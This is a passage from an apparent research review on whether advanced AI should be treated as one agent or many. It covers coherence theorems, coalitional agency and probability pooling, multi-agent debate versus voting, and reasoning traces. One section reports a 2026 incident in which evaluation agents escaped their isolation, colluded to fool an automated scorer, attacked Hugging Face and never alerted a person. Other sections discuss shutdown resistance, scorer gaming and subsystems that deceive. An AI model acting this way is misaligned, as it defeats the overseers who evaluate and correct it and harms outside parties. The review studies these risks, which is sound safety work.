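Both members prefer the first bet, member 1 because it wants B and expects rain, and member 2 because it wants A+ and expects a dry day. A unified agent that averaged their beliefs would give rain a chance of 0.5 and be indifferent between the bets, even though both members prefer the first. If the unified agent ranks A+ above B, it will choose the first bet only if it thinks rain is less likely than not. If it ranks B higher, it must think rain is more likely than not. So to choose the first bet, it has to agree with the same member about both the prizes and the weather.

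Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that a group that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must sometimes be a dictatorship. If the members' beliefs differ, and their values are not just combinations of one another's, the group has to take both its beliefs and its values from a single member.

The members can avoid this by giving up fixed weights. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, proved that groups with different beliefs do best when their members bet influence on their disagreements. Each member's weight is multiplied by the probability that member gave to what happened. If the committee starts with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. B is then worth 1.8 to the group and A+ 1.1, so it chooses B. After a dry day the weights are reversed and it chooses A+. This is the bet both members wanted. But the group's values now depend on the weather,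 so no single utility function over A, A+ and B describes it. Wentworth and Lorell also thought that bets or insurance might save their argument when beliefs differ, but Critch's result suggests that a group that made such bets would not be a unified agent in the ordinary sense.

### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against the step from avoiding exploitation to having a utility function. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems supposed to prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this.

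The best-known theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's choices fit a utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern gambles. Transitivity means that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Their theorem is not about losing money or missing opportunities. The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim because it is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

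Money-pump arguments try to fill this gap, but Thornley thinks the ones for completeness fail. He distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two identical pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. The committee has a preferential gap between A and B, since improving A to A+ does not help it choose.

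The usual money pump against such gaps uses a third outcome, A−, which is a little worse than A. An agent that has A might swap it for B because it has no preference between them, and then swap B for A− for the same reason. It would then have A− when it could have kept A, but nothing forces it to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent remember what it has given up and never choose anything worse. If it can foresee the trades, it can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, and no pump of this kind works on it.

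Wentworth and Lorell's contract is a different challenge, because their committee loses by refusing trades. Thornley replies that vetoing each trade separately is only one way of acting on incomplete preferences. If the committee has A and foresees that taking B will lead to an offer of A+, it can make both swaps, and each member gains a point. An agent that cannot foresee the second offer won't notice that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a designer with foresight might complete the preferences of an agent that lacks it, but this is weaker than the original conclusion that advanced agents would complete their own preferences.

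One answer is that Thornley's policy gradually completes an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent once gave up A+ for B, and later has to choose between A and B. It must take B, since A is worse than something it has given up, so the gap between A and B has closed. This could happen often over a long life. But the resulting ranking depends on the order of the choices, and an observer could not have predicted it. Predicting that the agent will end up with *some* utility function is not very useful if it could be any of many.

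Others answered that completeness was always the weakest of the four conditions, and that the argument against circular preferences remains strong. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness. The argument against simple circles, where the agent strictly prefers each outcome to the one before, seems to survive this objection. But an agent can avoid circles and still have no utility function, as Wentworth's committee does.

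I think Thornley is right about the theorems, and that Wentworth and Lorell are right that a system without foresight can face pressure towards unity when a process with foresight shapes it.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful without resisting shutdown. This safeguard might not last if every such agent tended to complete its preferences. Researchers can measure how complete the preferences of trained language models are.

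### Coalitional agency

In 2025, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a theory he calls *coalitional agency*. He describes an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which is a coalition of smaller ones, and he names *The Society of Mind* as an earlier statement of the idea. But Minsky held that each level should do less than the one above it, while Ngo wants one theory that holds at every scale, from parts of a mind to whole countries. Such a theory might describe how subagents combine, but it would not explain how the smallest ones came to have beliefs and goals.

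Ngo thinks a weighted sum of its members' utilities is a poor model of a coalition. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally, a group that maximises a weighted sum will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who gets it. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but a group that maximises expected utility can never value a coin toss above both of its results. Ngo grants that ideal bargainers would do well to agree in advance to give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each could expect more cake that way. In practice, he says, the deal would give both a strong reason to lie about the costs while they bargained, and whoever realised that no more cake was coming would want to break it.

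The committee's members have the same incentive to lie. With equal weights, the committee chooses A+, which has a total value of 3, over B, which has a total of 2. If member 1 claims that B is worth 4 to it, B's total rises to 4 and the committee chooses B. Member 2 can respond by exaggerating the value of A+, and the totals soon stop reflecting what the options are worth to the members.

Ngo therefore expects subagents to agree on *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each does best by being honest. A familiar example is having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. He suggests that a coalition might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions (like those among Chang's agents) to choose actions, and votes to settle values. He favours a random ballot for the votes, which picks one member's favourite, with each member's chance of being picked equal to their share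 of the vote.

If the committee used a random ballot, B and A+ would each have an even chance, and neither member could gain by naming anything but its true favourite. Member 1 could expect 1.5 and member 2 could expect 1. If there were also a compromise, C, worth 1.6 to each, both would do better by naming C than by each naming its favourite. But if member 2 names C, member 1 can go back to naming B and expect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8, and member 2 has the same incentive to go back to A+. The members would therefore still need some way to hold each other to the compromise.

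Ngo hopes to show that idealised bargaining between subagents would produce something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. One could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He calls the work vague and tentative, and has not proved that bargaining would produce this combination.

### Pooling probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove exact results about a simpler model. They represent each agent by a single list of probabilities, which serves as both its predictions and its goals. For example, an agent that wants to eat gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They use the logarithm because language models learn by increasing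 the logarithm of the probability they give to the next word.

A group can combine such lists in two ways. A *linear pool* takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities, which amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. A *logarithmic pool* raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the logarithmic pool is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to these utilities.

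Two subagents are deciding how to spend an evening. Both mostly favour staying in, but one would quite like to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. The story is invented, but the probabilities below follow a construction by Lee and colleagues.

| | Stay in | Cinema | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
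| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Acting alone, each subagent has an expected utility of −0.333. The numbers are negative because the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative. The linear pool lowers each subagent's expected utility to −0.561 because it often leads to the outing that the subagent likes least. The logarithmic pool raises it to −0.204 because each subagent gives the other's outing a very low probability, which almost rules that outing out.

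Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone when there are at least three possible outcomes, but not when there are only two. With two outcomes, the pool always falls between the members' probabilities, so moving it towards one member moves it away from another. Lee and colleagues also prove that in some groups no choice of weights benefits every member, and that a subagent may benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses.

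In the example, subagent 1 could get an expected utility of −0.106 by staying in every evening without joining the pool, which is better than the pool gives it. The pool helps largely because it makes the most popular outcome more certain. Agents that chose the best available option, as the members of Wentworth's committee try to, would already have that gain. Because the model uses one list for both beliefs and goals, it also cannot describe the committee's disagreement about rain, in which what the members want differs from what they expect.

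The mathematics fits language models closely in one respect. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If several parts of the network each add something to the scores, the result is a logarithmic pool. But Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any list of probabilities into any number of different "subagents". The fact that a model's probabilities can be split this way is therefore no evidence that the model contains subagents, and Lee and colleagues state that the components need not match any mechanism inside it.

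Lee and colleagues apply the model to the *Waluigi effect*, the claim that training a language model to be helpful can make the opposite character easier to bring out. The helpful character is called Luigi and the hostile one Waluigi, after two rivals in Nintendo's games. They prove that if training increases Luigi's weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, Waluigi's weight must also rise to cancel the change, provided that Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi and no friendly component loses weight. The result depends mainly on the requirement that behaviour stay nearly constant, much as a driver who presses the accelerator and keeps the same speed must also be using the brake. They also prove that, for the same small amount of change, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Both results are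 approximations for small changes, and only experiments could establish whether real training works this way.

### Keeping a bargain inside one mind

Courts can enforce a contract between companies, but the members of a committee inside a mind may have nothing similar to enforce their agreements. Once the committee has A and someone offers B, member 2 knows that it will lose from the trade, so it has every reason to use its old veto. Thaler and Shefrin's planner deals with this kind of problem by locking money away, which requires help from outside the mind.

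Repeating the same even chance could also enforce the deal. A veto now saves member 2 one point, but if it also ends the agreement, member 2 loses an average of 0.5 points in every later round. Member 2 therefore does better by keeping the agreement as long as it expects more than two further rounds and cares about them as much as the present one. This resembles Ainslie's idea that people become more patient by treating each choice as a precedent. Repetition works badly when the members know which round is last. Member 2 would use its veto in that round, and if member 1 expects this, the reason to cooperate in the round before also disappears.

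Private information can prevent the members from reaching a bargain. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only how much they themselves value an item, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Parts of one mind might avoid this problem if they could inspect one another directly, but Minsky's agencies mostly couldn't, because they used different internal languages.

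These theorems apply only to parts that are already subagents. They don't cover Minsky's Grasp, for example, because it cannot agree to a contract or exaggerate the value of closing the hand. The more elaborate bargains also require subagents that can predict offers and remember promises.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might set the terms. This removes most of these difficulties, because the parts need not bargain, tell the truth or keep promises. Training adjusts all the parts together, but it can favour a settlement only if the settlement improves results on the training tasks. If the choice between A and B almost never arises in those tasks, settling it improves results very little, and the system may finish training with the gap still in place.

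## Arguments for treating advanced AI as one agent or as many

Training can leave some of a system's conflicts unsettled, so engineers have to decide whether to treat the system as one agent. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of one language model. Some copies write software, others check it, and one assigns the work. The company could treat them as a single agent or as a hundred agents that work together, and it would take different precautions in each case.

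| | If the copies are one agent | If they are many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goals to predict | One set of preferences that explains what the whole group does | Each copy's goals, and the effects of their interactions |
| Conflict and collusion | Conflict is a fault that training may remove, and collusion is impossible without a second party | Copies may obstruct one another, or cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them as checks |
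| What to align | The shared goals | Each copy, and the rules under which the copies work together |
| Shutdown and correction | Stopping or retraining the one system is enough | Every copy that could continue the work has to stop, and a correction to one may not reach the others |

A company that runs many copies of an AI could make a mistake by treating them as one agent or as many. If the copies share one set of goals, a copy that checks software gives little protection against the copies that write it. If they are many agents, testing one copy alone reveals little about what a hundred will do together. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar problem with shutdown. An AI system may create other programs to work for it, and if people shut down the original, these programs "may not get the message".

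### The case for one agent

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the single-agent view. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, unless their designers prevent it. The argument begins with money pumps, which *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, explains: rivals can profit from an agent's inconsistencies, so economic competition and natural selection tend to remove them. But these pressures affect only the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. An AI system that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to look for all of its weaknesses in advance, and to remove any it could fix without using too many resources.

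Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. If its designers also want it to play draughts, it needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Once it has a definite ranking, it has a reason to protect it, because a later version with different goals would work against the present ones. It also has a reason to resist being turned off, since it can't play chess when off. If its designers stopped it from changing its own code, it might build other programs to do the forbidden work.

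He applied the same reasoning to "collective agents" with many components. He thought such an agent often behaves irrationally because two or more of its parts are individually rational but conflict with each other. On this view, a divided system is a single agent that has not yet resolved its internal conflicts.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He also described a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds, which he thought might become one mind if its parts were integrated closely enough.

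Training adjusts all of a language model's parts together, which gives some further support to the single-agent view. If one part kept adding features to a program while another kept removing them, the model would finish few tasks, and training would probably weaken one of them.

Omohundro's argument is a good reason to expect fewer open conflicts in more capable systems. But he also argues, from the expected utility theorem, that an agent without a utility function can be exploited, and Wentworth's committee of members with vetoes is a counterexample. His argument also assumes a system that already pursues a goal in the world and can change itself, and many useful AI systems may do neither.

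### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought researchers had based their idea of AI as a single agent on an idealised picture of human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed an alternative called *Comprehensive AI Services*, in which general intelligence consists of a very large range of services that each perform some task. One of these tasks is developing new services, and agents are just one of the many kinds of product.

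Drexler accepts that a good service should make consistent choices, but he points out that this requirement can be trivial to meet. A system that never acts cannot contradict itself, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once. Better knowledge of the world would help a program that turns one text into another translate better, without giving it any reason to prevent people from turning it off. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, as a warning that a brilliant machine might have terrible aims. Drexler replies that if this is true, very high intelligence can also go with a small task that ends when the translation is finished.

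Drexler answers Omohundro's argument about self-improvement by arguing that an AI service doesn't have to improve itself. Developing a better translator, for example, is a task for a separate service. AI could therefore speed up AI research considerably without any system rewriting its own code.

Drexler also rejects the inference that many agents amount to one. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and a group of rational agents may reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. He regards some conflict as useful, as when a client asks one service to design a bridge and a competing service to find faults in the design. Treating the two services as a single agent leaves out the client's ability to choose which one to consult.

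One reply is that many customers want results more than services. Someone who wants to be rich would pay for a system that could earn money for months with little supervision, and such a system would need plans, memory and persistence. Drexler grants that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might appear without anyone intending it. He calls this "a real concern". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what people will build and how often agent-like behaviour will appear by accident.

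Drexler's expectation of narrow systems has not held up well. He thought each system would stay specialised because unnecessary abilities would waste resources. In his view, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. Language models now translate, write programs and plan journeys with the same parameters. However, people mostly use these models in separate runs that end when the task does, which is closer to a service than to Omohundro's chess robot.

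### Parts that acquire aims of their own

A service can also contain a goal that nobody gave it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the general problem *subsystem alignment* in their 2018 essay *Embedded Agency*. An agent can't solve a hard problem in one step, so it has to find or build subsystems that handle parts of the problem. If it chooses them by their results, it may choose one that is pursuing a goal, and that goal may match the agent's own only in the situations where the agent tested the subsystem. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

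In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent has one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that tries to achieve good results, as measured by those beliefs. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be easier than improving the world. They acknowledge that treating the two as separate agents isn't very realistic, but the example shows how a system could defeat itself without any outside enemy.

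Defenders of the single-agent view can answer that training should remove a part that works against the whole, because such a part lowers performance. But training does little about a conflict that rarely arises during it, as with the committee's unsettled choices. The same danger applies to Drexler's services, since developers also select them by results. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether trained models contain such parts.

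Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks that choosing one level is a mistake. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he argued that agents often consist of other agents, as a country contains companies and a company contains people. Game theory is good at describing players at the same level, such as two competing firms, but much less useful for describing how a firm treats its employees or how they may weaken it. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes how the whole and its parts affect each other and treats both as agents at once.

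Little of that theory exists yet, though Lee, Kondor and Ngo have contributed a small piece by proving that a subagent can gain by joining a group while one of the subagent's own parts loses. Researchers can still ask which level best predicts a particular behaviour. For example, a firm that acts like a single profit-seeker when it sets prices may look like many people when its workers go on strike.

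### General intelligence across many systems

Drexler hoped that a world of services would be easier to control than a world with one powerful agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues are less reassuring in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. For instance, four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone if one divided up the work, another found company filings, a third extracted the figures and a fourth analysed the trends.

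Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups partly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. They also point to gaps in what individual models could do, though the economic argument doesn't depend on these gaps and part of the evidence for them is out of date. They noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

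A patchwork could become general without a clear moment when it does so. It might grow gradually, or change suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve a broad range of problems that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also suggest, drawing on philosophy, that a group can have beliefs and motives different from those of its members. If so, the patchwork might be both a collection and an agent, much as Kulveit describes.

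*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that well-aligned agents can still form an organisation that fails. Agents may agree too early on a wrong answer, or pass on an error by reusing one another's work. For example, if ten agents worked in sequence, each made a serious mistake 5% of the time, and none corrected an earlier mistake, the final result would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being sound. An inspector who tested each agent alone would still find it 95% reliable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

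Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the strongest claims for the collective view. They call the basic assumption behind the idea of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy. They expect AI agents to copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and recombine the results, with each copy able to do the same.

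Evans and colleagues think correcting one model at a time, as a parent corrects a child, will not work for billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment*, which relies on roles and rules. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, some AI systems would be assigned to check others, with people taking part.

The historical comparison is weaker than its proponents suggest. Human intelligence grew through institutions partly because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy a trained one. Developers can enlarge and copy models, so a single system may improve in ways people could not. But the proposal for institutions doesn't depend on the prediction that AI will grow as human intelligence did, since even one very capable model may run as thousands of copies.

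### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident provided evidence about how many copies behave together. OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. Some agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

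The investigators came from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' messages and to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators write that, apart from the exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agents were copies of more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was unusually persistent.

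The agents could have been one agent in many places, many agents with separate interests, or an organisation. Each description leads to different expectations.

| Description | What one would expect | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Any copy gives up its own task whenever that helps the group, without persuasion | Many took such risks, but some hesitated, tried to delay or withdrew |
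| Many separate agents | Agents share work mainly in return for something, and leave costly work to others | Most shared freely, explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no free-riding |
| An organisation | Agents delegate work, set rules for shared resources and dispute who has authority | All of these occurred, and agents followed the rules sensibly in many cases, though not in all |

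The risks that agents took for others look like the best evidence for treating the group as a single agent. According to METR (2026), one agent noted in its reasoning that an experiment would help its peers but not itself, and called this altruistic. Another wrote that it should "obey collective". But a self-interested agent would also volunteer if it believed its own task was already lost, and many of them believed that. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its own prospects might be close to zero. An agent that had proposed one type of risky experiment dropped its own version when the danger to its task seemed too great.

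Agents pressured others that hesitated, which would be unnecessary if they all shared one set of preferences. One agent that had promised to take part in an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, and another urged it to honour its commitment. Agents also overwrote one another's work. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages so that recipients could check who sent them.

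The description of many separate agents fits the evidence little better. Each agent had its own task and score, yet most shared useful discoveries. METR asked an AI system to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact counts are unreliable, but a common interest in the scorer would explain much of the cooperation without a shared identity.

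The details best fit an organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with it. But it was not in charge of everything. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and hundreds changed their plans when they learned of progress there. Agents could also veto one another's proposals. One asked permission to email a real researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Another waited only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

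It was a strange organisation, however. More than 50 agents were taking part within hours of the first message, and they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. The investigators suggest that the agents could do this because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Tomašev and colleagues had predicted that copies of one model would have fewer conflicts with each other, and in this case their similarity seems to have helped them cheat together.

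It may also have made the agents poor checks on one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join, but METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a person. Suppose that 100 agents each have a 5% chance of reporting misconduct. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they are so alike that either all of them report it or none does, that chance rises to 95%. The lack of reports in July doesn't prove that the agents' decisions were linked, because 1,200 independent agents would often all stay silent too if each had a very small chance of reporting. In either case, adding more copies of the same models would have been an unreliable safeguard.

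The July incident is a problem for Drexler, who thought developers could cleanly prevent services from adapting to one another in order to collude. His example was a fixed function, such as a translation program, which has no means of negotiating. The agents in July could negotiate, and the isolation that should have stopped them failed. The incident is also awkward for Evans and colleagues, because the agents created roles, rules and vetoes on their own and used them mostly to cheat more effectively. Some treated the group as the proper authority to tell about a problem and did not look for a way to tell people.

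Testing the agents one at a time would have missed some of what they could do. METR judged that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments needed one agent to finish its run and others to receive the result afterwards. But the group's behaviour also depended on tendencies present in individual agents, such as continuing after recognising that an action was out of bounds. To prevent a repetition, a developer would have to address both how the agents interact and how each one behaves.

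On 6 July, while dealing with a related security problem, OpenAI erased the messages on an earlier channel that agents were using. This removed what the first group had learned, but the models still had the same tendencies, and by 8 July new agents had found a way to communicate again. Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running on 12 July. The attack's failure to produce much of use also contributed to the fall. But their messages remained, and after the period that METR studied, a later group of agents found the channel and adopted the practice of signing messages.

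## Whether language models reason as several voices

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found their own way to exchange messages. Researchers had been making copies of language models talk to one another since 2023, hoping a group would give better answers than one copy. More recently, researchers have studied whether a single model holds something like a conversation with itself while it works on a problem.

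### Copies that debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a method inspired by *The Society of Mind*. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After a few rounds the copies usually agree. On maths problems, debate gave more accurate answers than a single copy or a majority vote. These copies are far more capable than Minsky's simple agents, since each can attempt the whole problem alone.

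A vote among copies of a language model is an important comparison because it can improve accuracy without any communication between them. A model chooses its words partly at random, so its copies may give different answers to the same question. If five copies each have a 60% chance of answering a two-choice question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time.

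*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the benefit of debate comes from this effect. The researchers put questions from seven standard tests to five copies of a small model, and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with nine versions of debate. The versions differed in which answers each copy read and in the number of rounds.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
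|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72% | 62% |
| Best version of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Some versions of debate did worse than a single copy of the model. The gap between voting and debate was widest on simple arithmetic, where a vote among copies of Qwen was right 99% of the time and the best version of debate was right 84% of the time.

To explain this, Choi and colleagues treat each copy's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a copy has three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. In each round it sees the group's five answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each. On average three of the five are right, so its expected belief after the round is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%. A lucky round might raise the belief to 80% and an unlucky one might lower it to 40%, but the expected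 value never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

In this example, a vote after one round of debate is right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than an immediate vote. All five copies have learned from the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake. This may help explain a result from Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025). *Voting or Consensus?* compared seven ways for a group of models to reach a decision, and found that adding agents improved the answers but adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse.

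Debate is supposed to help because a copy can read another's argument and find the mistake in it, but copies in the urn model only count answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with one by Hu and colleagues, in which copies use one another's answers to infer the idea behind the question. Hu's group proved that debate in their model can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how copies respond to one another.

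Choi and colleagues also showed that debate works better when any copy that reaches the correct answer has to keep it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so they also tried having copies sometimes adopt the majority's answer. With two rounds, this scored 76%, still slightly below a plain vote.

Reported exceptions are small. When Choi's group assigned the copies roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.0% on a test of graduate-level science for its combination of debate and weighted voting, against 52.5% when a simple vote of independent copies made the final decision, a difference of three questions if the test was the usual set of 198. Most of this evidence comes from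 models far weaker than the best current ones, and stronger copies may be better at recognising a good argument. Even so, the evidence gives a reason to ask whether the conversation or the number of attempts was responsible whenever a group of voices does well.

### Voices in a reasoning trace

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. The traces often contain remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason better because they simulate an exchange among several perspectives, which they call a *society of thought*. Two of these colleagues, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also predicted that the next great growth in intelligence would come from societies of AI agents.

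Kim and colleagues collected reasoning traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which they also asked to reason step by step. Each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart started from the same or a closely related model, so differences between them are likely to come from later training. The study also included two ordinary Llama models for comparison, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

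Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. For each behaviour, the last column below gives the length-adjusted difference between QwQ-32B and its ordinary partner in the share of traces where the behaviour appeared more than once.

| Behaviour | What the judge looked for | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | A question that the trace goes on to answer | 46 |
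| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea, assumption or approach | 38 |
| Conflict of perspectives | Disagreement or correction, such as "No, actually..." | 29 |
| Reconciliation | An attempt to combine conflicting views | 34 |

DeepSeek-R1 was 35 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on questions, 21 on shifts and 19 on reconciliation. The large ordinary models showed little more of this behaviour than the small ones, so size alone does not seem to produce it. R1 also showed more of it on harder problems. The judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with correlations from 0.63 for questions to 0.86 for conflicts.

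These results show that the reasoning models write differently, but none of the four behaviours requires two speakers. A person adding up a bill alone may write "Is that right? No, I forgot the tip". This contains a question, an answer and a correction, so it would count as conversational behaviour under this measure.

Kim and colleagues therefore gave the judge the harder task of counting the perspectives in a trace, filling in a short personality questionnaire for each, describing each one's expertise and identifying which one wrote each part. In R1's work on a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a planner, a specialist who recalled similar reactions and a sceptic who checked earlier assumptions. It found seven when R1 had to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One of the seven objected to a suggested phrase because it "wasn't in the original".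 The judge found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's trace.

The judge was tested on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants, with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. Weighted by the number of perspectives it found in the models' traces, its accuracy was 73%, so it may assign more than a quarter of the words in a trace to the wrong voice.

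This is good evidence that the judge can tell real speakers apart. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the judge would divide one person's thoughts among several imaginary people. Transcripts of individuals solving puzzles aloud would test that better. The judge found only one voice in V3's trace, so it does not split everything, but that trace also contained no changes of approach that might have led it to find more.

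Similar caution applies to the personality scores. The perspectives in reasoning models' traces varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, than those in ordinary models' traces. Kim and colleagues compare this with research on human teams, which can perform worse when their members differ in conscientiousness. However, a sentence that criticises the previous step is likely to sound disagreeable, and one that expresses doubt is likely to sound neurotic. The judge could assign different personalities to the two sentences even if they were only different stages of the same calculation.

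The reasoning models were also more accurate, and Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of their results to estimate how much of this advantage was associated with social behaviour in the trace. They put the share at more than 20% in the full paper, but at over 60% in the abstract on Google's research website. Such a large difference between two versions of the same study is a reason to put little weight on either figure. Both estimates are also based on correlations, and changing the behaviour directly gives better evidence about its effects.

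### Strengthening one feature

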